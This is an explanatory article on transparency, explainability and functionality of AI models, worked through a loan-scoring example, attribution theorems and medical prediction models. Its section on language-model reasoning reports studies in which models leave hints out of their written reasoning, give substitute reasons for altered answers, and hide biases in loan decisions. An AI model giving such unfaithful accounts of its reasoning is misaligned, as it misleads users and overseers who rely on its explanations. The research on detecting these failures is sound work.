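- 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model, how the company enforces its usage rules and whether it has a policy to protect whistleblowers.

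Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them for transparency. Seven submitted reports on themselves. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information, partly with an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models the scores are based on, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Both companies have released newer models since then.

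The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the three editions of the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a good test result reflects ability or prior exposure to the questions.

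The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, but the drop in 2025 is hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators and made several stricter. It also added four companies, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

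The score is a reasonable measure of how much a developer tells the public, but a poor measure of whether anyone can understand the model. Public weights earn one point, and no indicator tests whether a person can follow a calculation. A figure for water use counts as much as a list of the main data sources, and the score leaves out the downsides of openness. It also covers only the developer, so a lender that built a credit product on IBM's model could keep all its own decisions secret.

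### Public weights without understanding

Five of the 13 companies had released the weights of their models. Stanford CRFM reports that these five scored higher on average than the other eight, but DeepSeek got only 32 points and Alibaba 26. A company can release weights without releasing anything else. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

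Some developers go further, such as a Swiss public consortium that, according to Mozilla, released the weights, data and training code of a national language model. Outsiders with enough computing power can run such a model, record its intermediate calculations, or alter part of the network and see what changes. They could do little of this with a model available only through a company's website. But the model is still opaque even when the developer withholds nothing, because the weights are billions of numbers, and reading them does not explain why the model gave a particular answer.

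Whether such a model counts as transparent depends on the definition. Lipton uses the word for some understanding of the mechanism, so by his definition it is not transparent. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue that transparency and explainability both reduce opacity, but that only explainability leads to understanding. They illustrate this with decision trees of different sizes, since a reader can inspect every question in an enormous tree and still not understand it. They also argue that understanding depends on what the reader already knows, so the same disclosure may be enough for a developer but useless to an applicant. It seems clearest to use "transparency" for access and to ask separately whether anyone understands what they can see.

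### Transparency as answerability

The refused applicant needs answers to a few questions and has no use for billions of weights or most of the 100 disclosures. In October 2026, Brännström and colleagues proposed defining a system as transparent to people in a given role to the degree that it can answer what they legitimately need to know. Which needs are legitimate depends on the role's rights and responsibilities, including any legal right to an explanation.

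They represent a decision process as a network of places that hold information and steps that transform it. A question is a set of possible answers, and the system settles it if its network fits exactly one of them. The loan formula settles whether an applicant's postcode affects the score, because no postcode appears in it. It does not settle why the cut-off is 60. Brännström and colleagues then describe a role *R* by three things:

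*R* = ⟨*Q*, *S*, *V*⟩

*Q* is the set of legitimate questions, *S* is what people in role *R* know about how the process works, and *V* is the part of the running system whose actual values they can see. The system is transparent to *R* if *S* settles every question in *Q* about the design of the process and *V* settles every question about actual cases. Partial knowledge does little to make a system transparent. An applicant who knows that income and missed payments feed into the score, but not whether some undisclosed input does too, cannot tell how the score came about.

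Brännström and colleagues applied this to a municipality that was considering a commercial AI recruitment tool that interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. The researchers conducted more than ten hours of interviews, drew up 24 questions for five roles, and judged whether people in each role could answer them for each of three ways of using the tool. The table shows five of the questions.

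| Role and question | Before the tool | Tool checks basic requirements only | Tool's scores replace staff's first scores | Tool also decides who gets an interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate: was I hired, and if not, at what step did I drop out? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recruiter: does this candidate meet the criteria? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly for top-ranked candidates, no for the rest |
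| HR manager: which steps touch personal data, and can I trace it? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Appeals assessor: what was the decision based on? | Yes, through another role | Yes, through another role | Partly | Partly |
| Appeals assessor: did staff follow the procedure? | No | No | Partly | Partly |

Every column describes the same tool, so a measure of the tool alone would give the same result for each. When the tool determines who gets an interview, no member of staff sees the lower-ranked candidates, and a recruiter cannot say whether one of them met the criteria. In the last row, the tool makes selection easier to check because it leaves at least a partial record. Staff had kept few records of their selection meetings, so nobody could check them afterwards.

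The assessment also revealed a problem outside the scoring model. Outsourced human evaluators scored a minority of candidates, and the results did not show which ones. The evaluators took earlier answers into account when judging later ones, while the software scored each answer separately, so two identical scores could mean different things. Afterwards the provider had to disclose which candidates people had scored, and the municipality began to log its informal decisions. Inspecting the model's parameters more closely would not have led to these practical improvements.

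The proposal has important gaps. Brännström and colleagues deliberately set comprehension aside, so a question can count as answerable even if the candidate would not understand the answer. Their framework also does not determine which roles and questions belong on the list. A lender could leave out the people whose repayment records trained the model, or exclude applicants' questions about the cut-off, and still pass its own test. The ratings are the researchers' judgments about a single case and do not provide a scale for comparing organizations. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that was paid for the assessment, although the firm received nothing for the research.

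Mapping the process also does not show how an opaque model inside it works. The tool uses a language model to score free-text answers, and the researchers' network represents this as a single step with no internal detail. Their method shows where that step sits and whose questions depend on it, but not how the scoring works.

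## Explainability and the reasons for an output

An explanation of an output is an account of why a model produced that output rather than another. A lender could publish its data, code and formula and still leave an applicant not knowing why they were refused. A model is explainable to the degree that a person can get a usable and faithful account of its outputs.

*Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) defines faithfulness as how well an interpretation method reflects the model's actual decision process, which is close to what Murdoch and colleagues call descriptive accuracy. Luo and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from how much people trust the method, which other writers call plausibility. Suppose a loan officer tells the applicant who scored 57 that the problem was unstable employment. The applicant may well believe this,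 but the loan formula has no input for employment, so the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. It would be faithful to say that one missed payment cancels out four thousand of income, but the applicant may find that arbitrary. Luo and colleagues warn that a convincing but unfaithful method could be the worst case, because it can make people accept inaccurate or biased predictions.

### Two ways to explain the score of 57

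A feature attribution gives each input a share of the output. The average applicant scores 68 and this applicant scores 57, so the attribution divides the 11-point difference between income and missed payments. The best-known method uses the Shapley value from game theory, which splits a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) adapted it to models under the name SHAP. The calculation starts from the average score, before any of the applicant's inputs are known. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected score. That change can depend on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders.

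The order makes no difference for the loan formula if income and missed payments are independent, meaning that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Revealing the income of 50 thousand lowers the expected score from 68 to 63, and revealing the four missed payments lowers it to 57. In the opposite order, the score goes from 68 to 62 to 57. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves the general rule for linear models with independent inputs:

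attribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

- Income: 0.5 × (50 − 60) = −5
- Missed payments: −2 × (4 − 1) = −6

The result changes if the inputs are related. Suppose applicants with an income of 50 thousand average two missed payments, and applicants with four missed payments average an income of 52 thousand. Revealing income first now lowers the expected score to 61, and revealing missed payments then lowers it by another 4 points. Revealing missed payments first lowers it to 58, and revealing income then lowers it by another 1 point. Averaging the two orders gives −4 for income and −7 for missed payments, although neither the formula nor the applicant has changed.

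The main reason for an output also depends on the comparison group. If a lender compared the applicant with approved borrowers, who averaged an income of 66 thousand and half a missed payment, income would account for −8 points and missed payments for −7. The main reason given in a refusal letter would then be income, instead of missed payments as in the original comparison.

A counterfactual explanation needs no comparison group, because it only states a change to the input that would have changed the output. An income of 56 thousand would have been enough. So would two missed payments instead of four, which would have given a score of 61. Three missed payments would have given 59, which is too low, but three with an income of 52 thousand would have reached the required 60. All of these statements are true, so someone has to choose which to give the applicant. The applicant might be able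 to earn more but cannot undo a missed payment, although a counterfactual about missed payments could still help someone contest the record.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Anyone can check these explanations against the loan formula. For an opaque model, researchers need indirect tests.

One way to test an explanation is to remove what it identifies as important and see whether the output changes. If the lender replaces the four missed payments with the average, which is one, the score rises by 6 points, as the attribution implies. The test is harder to interpret when several inputs carry the same information, because a model that used one of them may give the same output without it by relying on another.

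In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 exam-style medical questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, all since replaced by newer models. Each model answered the questions and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers then blanked out the part of the question behind one reasoning step at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, which they take as a sign that the written reasoning often did not determine it. That conclusion may be too strong, because a medical case often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model that used all of them could lose one and still give the same answer.

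Researchers can also build a known cause into a model and check whether an explanation method identifies it. For example, they could train a loan model to subtract 10 points for one postcode, then use the method to explain the scores of people who live there. They would know the right answer, which is rarely possible otherwise. But a method that finds an artificial cause may still miss the subtler influences that a model picks up from ordinary data.

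The remaining approach is to use the explanation to predict the model's outputs on new inputs, much as people do in Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded evaluations. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be self-consistent, describes a version for written reasoning. Researchers change the factors that the reasoning presented as decisive and check whether the new answer matches what the reasoning implies.

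Results from one test of an explanation's faithfulness may not hold for another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, discusses tests that alter the model and tests that work through the text. In one test of the first kind, researchers make a model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and see whether its answer changes. According to the thesis, training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its results on others. A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore means little without the test that supports it.

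### What an attribution cannot reveal

Applicants may want to use an attribution to work out how to raise their score, but this takes some care even with the loan formula. An applicant with no missed payments gets an attribution of +2 for that input, but missing a payment would lower the score. An applicant with one missed payment gets an attribution of 0, although each missed payment lowers the score by two points. Because the formula is linear, someone who knows the averages can usually calculate the weights from the attributions.

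Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this kind of inference can fail completely for more flexible models. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The attribution method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between this output and the average output for a comparison group (or a single comparison input).
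- The method is linear. If a model simply adds up a separate function of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. The model itself does not have to be linear.
- The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the comparison group includes values outside the range that the applicant is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that combine any behavior of interest near the applicant's value with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

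SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's slopes along a straight path from a comparison input to the actual input.

Suppose an applicant uses an attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls as income increases slightly. Let specificity be the lowest chance of a correct conclusion across all the models in which the score rises in a given way. Let sensitivity be the lowest chance across all those in which it falls in a given way. The theorem states that, for any rule the applicant uses to read the attribution,

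specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin instead of using the attribution gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. So no way of interpreting the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof works because a complete method takes account of outputs far from the applicant. For example, two models that use only income might both give this applicant a score of 57. Near an income of 50 thousand, scores rise with income in one model and fall in the other. A developer can adjust the scores for much higher or lower incomes until the average score is 62 in both models. By completeness, the attribution for income must then be 57 − 62 = −5 in both, so an applicant who sees −5 cannot tell whether earning more would help. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to extend this result to models with many inputs.

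This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. They then compared these judgments with the results of varying the input directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images.

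The theorem applies only to someone who has just the attribution. A person who can run the model can test other incomes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model is sensitive to small changes in 10 inputs, provided its output cannot change too abruptly. The check would detect over 90% of sensitive models and never misclassify a model that isn't sensitive. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover ensembles of trees, whose outputs change in steps, though a similar construction seems possible for them.

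*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When inputs are correlated, several models can fit the data about equally well while relying on different inputs. Suppose the lender adds data on savings, which closely track income. One training run might produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another might produce one that relies mostly on savings. A ranking of inputs that is faithful to each model will change between them, unless it leaves income and savings unranked. A lender that has to state the main reason for a refusal could therefore give the same applicant a different reason after routine retraining.

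### Explanations of language models

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If a bank asked such a model to assess the loan application, the reasoning might state that four missed payments indicate a high risk. This explanation may be incomplete, although it looks ideal because it is in ordinary language and comes before the answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) points out that even reasoning that a model needs to solve a task may leave out some of the information behind its answer. Developers can also change what the reasoning contains by rewarding or penalizing it in training.

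Other researchers look for explanations inside the network by trying to identify circuits, groups of internal components that together carry out part of a calculation, such as recognizing that a name has appeared before. They then switch off or alter a component while the model runs and check whether the output changes as they predicted. In the loan case, a circuit account might trace how the words "four missed payments" made the model more likely to produce the word "refuse." This kind of account describes the computation itself, but it usually covers only part of it, on a narrow set of prompts. Researchers also have to interpret what each component does, and they can get that wrong.

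Written reasoning affects a model's answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 lists on which one item, such as Einstein, appeared more than 99% of the time. They then inserted into the model's own reasoning a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were mild, such as pseudoscientific groups' misuse of Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as a hatred of humans. Afterwards they asked the model why the item was missing.

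| Model | Lists that kept the item, extreme reason | Lists that kept the item, mild reason | Later answers that gave the extreme reason | Later answers that gave the mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

The models often gave unrelated reasons instead, such as a wish to cover a range of fields. These rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers seem to have asked the question after every altered run, including runs where the item stayed on the list. That cannot explain the results of the two Qwen models, which nearly always dropped the item. Hao and colleagues also found that patterns of activity inside the networks linked to sycophancy and deception were strong while the models gave these substitute reasons. This correlation does not establish that the patterns caused the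 answers.

It is also hard to tell from the text which parts of the reasoning mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by interrupting small Qwen3 models after each step of their reasoning on mathematics problems. They let the model finish 50 times from each point and recorded how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is then

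importance = P(original answer after the step) − P(original answer before the step)

In one geometry problem, two steps that read almost alike both raised the possibility of an earlier mistake. One had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the other increased it from about 52% to 94%. For the smallest model without extended reasoning, fewer than 2% of steps clearly changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

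Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The best model scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained specifically for the task did better, but still reached only 10–20% of that maximum on correct solutions. The measure is limited because it can assign no importance to a necessary step if the model would have written something equivalent anyway.

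### How often written reasoning omits an influence

Most experiments on omissions plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) extended their design to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as an influence if the model switched to the hinted answer.

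This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that Young added as text, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it. The rate also depended heavily on the type of hint. It was 79.4% for a hint supposedly taken from a stolen answer key, 53.9% for the opinion of a Stanford professor, and 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

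These percentages depend heavily on the method used to classify the reasoning. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh by the first method, with 68.3%, and first by the second, with 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its rate in 2025. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his definition of acknowledgment was broader, and that the model may have changed. The experiments establish that omissions are common, but no single rate describes how faithful a model is.

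People who see only a model's final answer learn much less about what influenced it than people who also see its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in another 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither, so someone reading only the answer would have missed the hint about two thirds of the time. Afolabi and colleagues found something similar in three commercial models answering medical questions. When a hint recommended a wrong answer, the models chose it 74–85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half the cases.

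Even reasoning that mentions a hint may contribute little to the answer. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 moral dilemmas with and without a hint. At least one step of the reasoning made a clear difference to the answer in 58% of responses without the hint, but only 15% of those with it. In most of the hinted cases, the model's answer was fixed before it wrote the reasoning.

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for influences that nobody had planted. In one of their tasks, seven language models acted as loan officers and decided on 2,500 synthetic applications. Another language model suggested factors that might matter and wrote two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in that factor. The researchers reported a factor as an unmentioned influence if it shifted the approval rate by a statistically significant amount and the reasoning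 cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application linked them to a minority religion. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its reasoning treated the debts as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Two of Google's Gemma models approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often and usually did not mention the tone.

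Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by secretly instructing a model to favor or disfavor particular factors, and the method detected 34 of 40 such biases. The evidence is better for the overall shift in approvals than for the claim that any one explanation was unfaithful. Each version of an application got only one response, so some decisions may have changed by chance and not because of the factor being tested. In those cases, an explanation would not be unfaithful for leaving that factor out.

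### The dispute over post hoc explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post hoc explanation of an opaque model must be unfaithful to it for some inputs. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the opaque version. If a simple approximation agrees with the lender's ensemble for 90% of applicants, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a refused applicant cannot tell whether they are among them.

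A model that reproduces another model's outputs may not explain them, because the two can calculate the same outputs in different ways. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an approximation could use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS had calculated without it. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and she wants developers to use readable models for high-stakes decisions.

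*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) argues that post hoc explanations can be useful even though they only approximate a model. Doctors' explanations often don't match the process that produced their judgments either, yet people rely on them. Scientists also learn from idealized models that are false. The paper cites a study in which post hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. In another, radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they saw which areas of an X-ray had influenced the model than when they saw only its output. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that explanations made teams perform worse in other studies, so they claim only that post hoc explanations help under some conditions.

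The two sides partly have different users in mind. A radiologist can look at the X-ray and judge whether the highlighted area contains a lesion, so an imperfect explanation can still be useful. A refused applicant usually has nothing to check the explanation against. Hatherley and colleagues concede in a note that a good justification may not identify what would change a decision. They describe a manager who turns down a proposal by citing a real lack of money but is actually worried about their own role, so finding the money would not change the decision. Similarly, an applicant who hears that missed payments caused the refusal might spend years paying on time and still be refused because the model had relied on something else.

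Rudin's argument is strongest against a second model meant to imitate an opaque one across all inputs. It does not rule out narrower statements that are exactly true. If the lender reruns its ensemble with an income of 56 thousand and the application passes, then that income would have led to approval, even though nobody can follow the calculation. The applicant still would not know why 56 thousand was enough, and the statement might stop being true when the lender retrains the model.

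## Functionality and whether the model works

Functionality covers what a model does and whether it does the job people use it for. A complete list of which applicants the loan formula approves and refuses describes what it does, but doesn't show who later repaid. People also use the word for what a user has to understand about a system, including what it is for and what its output means.

### Behavior, meaning and performance

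Someone can describe a model's behavior without looking inside it, by recording its outputs for many inputs. If a neural network gave the same scores as the loan formula, one more missed payment would lower the score by two points in both. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Transparency for Structured Data*, go further and train a network to behave in a chosen way. During training, they fit a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to the network's outputs around each example, and penalize the network for departing from it. They call the result functional transparency, though Creel uses that phrase for knowledge of the algorithm. They acknowledge that a network with a known pattern of behavior is not necessarily interpretable to people.

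A user can know how a model behaves and still misread its output. For example, a loan officer might be able to recite the formula but mistake the score of 57 for a 57% chance of repayment. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's AI Risk Management Framework, defines "interpretability" as the "meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes," and reserves "explainability" for accounts of the mechanism. An earlier version, NIST's *Draft Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), used a more practical test, which was whether people can use the output to make a meaningful decision.

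NIST is now revising the framework, and its suggestion that organizations can often address poor interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction could use revision. Such a description may not convey what the output means, since the loan officer could hear that 57 is 40 + 25 − 8 and still think it was a percentage.

Performance is also a separate matter. The loan formula works if applicants who score 60 or more repay often enough for the lender's purposes, and if it sorts applicants better than the lender's alternative. Doshi-Velez and Kim's "functionally-grounded evaluation" uses a proxy to judge explanations without human subjects, so despite its name, it does not test whether a model works.

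### The assumption that the product works

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that debates about AI ethics often take for granted that the systems work. Fairness researchers, for example, commonly ask how to balance fairness against accuracy, which presumes that the model was accurate before anyone adjusted it. Auditors of hiring tools concentrate on whether the tools select enough people from protected groups, and rarely mention whether the tools pick good employees.

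Similarly, they write that explanations telling people how to improve their chances are useful only when the underlying model works. This is slightly overstated, since an applicant may want to know how to get a loan even if the lender's model is worthless. But the explanation would then help the applicant meet a requirement that the lender has no good reason to impose.

Raji and colleagues could not find a fully satisfactory definition of functionality. "Fitness for intended use" fails because some intended uses are impossible. A product might meet its seller's claims and still not solve the buyer's problem, and "meeting expectations" is so broad that it covers most of AI ethics. They classified failures instead. From a crowdsourced database of more than 800 incidents, they selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted them into four classes.

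| Class of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Nothing connects the data to the prediction, or the necessary data do not exist | Software that claims to detect criminality from a person's face |
| Engineering failures | The design is unsuitable, the developers carry it out badly, or they leave out safeguards | Idaho's formula for disability benefits, whose developers had to discard two thirds of their records because of errors |
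| Deployment failures | Real conditions, hostile users or unplanned uses defeat the model | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photos in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches |
| Communication failures | The seller overstates or misdescribes what the product can do | Amazon promoted facial recognition with confidence thresholds of 80% or 85%, then said police should use 95% or 99% |

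The Amazon case also involved a misunderstanding of the output, because at least one police client did not know that it needed to change the default threshold.

The 283 cases show that these failures happen and can do serious harm, but not how common they are, because Raji and colleagues selected cases that had gone wrong. The cases also end in 2021, before chatbots came into wide use. Their argument about priorities is stronger, because a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its drawbacks. US law also gives regulators a fairly direct way to act, since the Federal Trade Commission can pursue misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive.

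### The pneumonia model

A model can predict accurately and still fail in its intended use. In the mid-1990s, a US research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the systems learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

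Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that asthma patients with pneumonia really did die less often in the records than pneumonia patients in general. This was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die under the usual care, while 25% would die if doctors treated them at home:

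P(death | asthma, usual care) = 5%

P(death | asthma, treatment at home) = 25%

A model trained on the hospital's records estimates the 5% risk with treatment, but someone deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know the 25% risk without it. Sending asthma patients home because of their low predicted risk would take away the treatment that had made the risk low.

The standard test on held-back examples can't detect this error, because the patients in those examples received the same care. A model that predicted 5% for asthma patients would do better on the test than one that predicted 25%, although the latter would be safer for triage.

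Caruana and colleagues later trained new models on the project's records of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. They compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Their preferred model adds up a separate curve for each of 46 inputs and a term for each of ten pairs of inputs. It had the highest AUC of the five models, 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It also assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma.

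Whether this model works depends on what it is used for. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use. A health insurer forecasting deaths under current care needs the 5%.

### What the behavior reveals and what the hospital knows

Describing the model's behavior is enough to show that asthma lowers the predicted risk. In the additive model, a reader can see this on a graph. With a neural network, someone could switch the asthma entry from "yes" to "no" for many patients and compare the outputs. Neither method reveals why asthma patients died less often, because that required knowing where hospitals sent them.

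Other parts of the model also made sense only to people who knew how the hospital had collected its data. The heart rate curve had an odd shape, so Caruana and colleagues went back to the records and found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and none had one between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered zero for any rate they considered normal. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients received earlier or more aggressive care too, but they had not confirmed it.

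The original project chose logistic regression over its neural networks, even though the networks were more accurate. The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma error in a network, such as removing that input, but they worried about similar errors that nobody had thought to look for. For instance, if pregnant women had also received especially intensive treatment, a network might have recommended sending them home.

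This is a good reason to prefer a readable model, but readers tend to notice only the patterns that surprise them. If intensive care had merely brought asthma patients' risk down to the average, the asthma graph would have been flat, and probably nobody would have worried about it. The model would still have underestimated the danger of treating these patients at home.

Repairing the model also requires outside knowledge. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The records are of little help in deciding how far to raise it, because they contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care.

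### Error rates for a particular job

NIST's *Measure*, a guide that accompanies the framework, advises organizations to test whether a system is fit for purpose and works as claimed. The purpose determines which errors to count. A lender can err by approving someone who defaults or by refusing someone who would have repaid. It can count the defaults, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The hospital's records had the same gap for asthma patients treated at home.

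Hospitals provide a current example of how to measure performance. Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that gives patients a score from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It updates the score every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits after four US health systems had started using it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the four health systems, they found the alert threshold at which the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases before onset.

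| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to flag 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Most alerts were false because sepsis is uncommon, even though the AUC was fairly high. Out of 1,000 patients at Michigan, about 41 develop sepsis, and the model flags 25 of them. It also flags 17% of the other 959, or about 163. Only 25 of the 188 flagged patients, or 13%, have sepsis. Wong and colleagues calculate that hospitals would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case caught when nurses need to know whether sepsis will begin within the next 12 hours.

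Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis during that time. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%.

The same score can mean different things at different hospitals. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a doctor who moved between them could easily misread a score of 25. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) caution that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

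An average can hide poor performance on some patients. Dutta and colleagues tested the same model on 198,494 visits in a Massachusetts hospital system and found an AUC of 0.89 overall, but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted. Very few of these patients had sepsis, and they are fairly easy to rank below seriously ill ones, which raises the overall AUC. Wong and colleagues also compared the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group.

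The result also depends on what counts as a correct answer. When Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores against three established definitions of sepsis, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

### Tests at new sites

A model may rely on patterns that hold only where its developers collected their data. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, based on studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined later studies by outside researchers and found an average AUC of 0.65 for the model, which hundreds of hospitals had put into use.

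The second version has done better in outside tests. Wong and colleagues found results close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported, and the new version outperformed the old one at all four health systems. The old version was a form of logistic regression, while the new one is a boosted ensemble of trees, so the less readable type of model worked better here. But all four systems had adjusted the new version to their own past patients before using it, so the study doesn't show how well the model would work at a hospital that skipped this step.

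Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients have on arrival than sepsis that develops during their stay. The model did worse at the two hospital systems that contributed only specialist referral centers, where patients tend to have more complicated conditions. A hospital could use this pattern to guess how well the model would work on its own patients, though Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital run its own test.

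### Monitoring after deployment

Performance can change as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUC every week for five and a half months and detected no decline. Only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their models after introducing them in 2024, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*.

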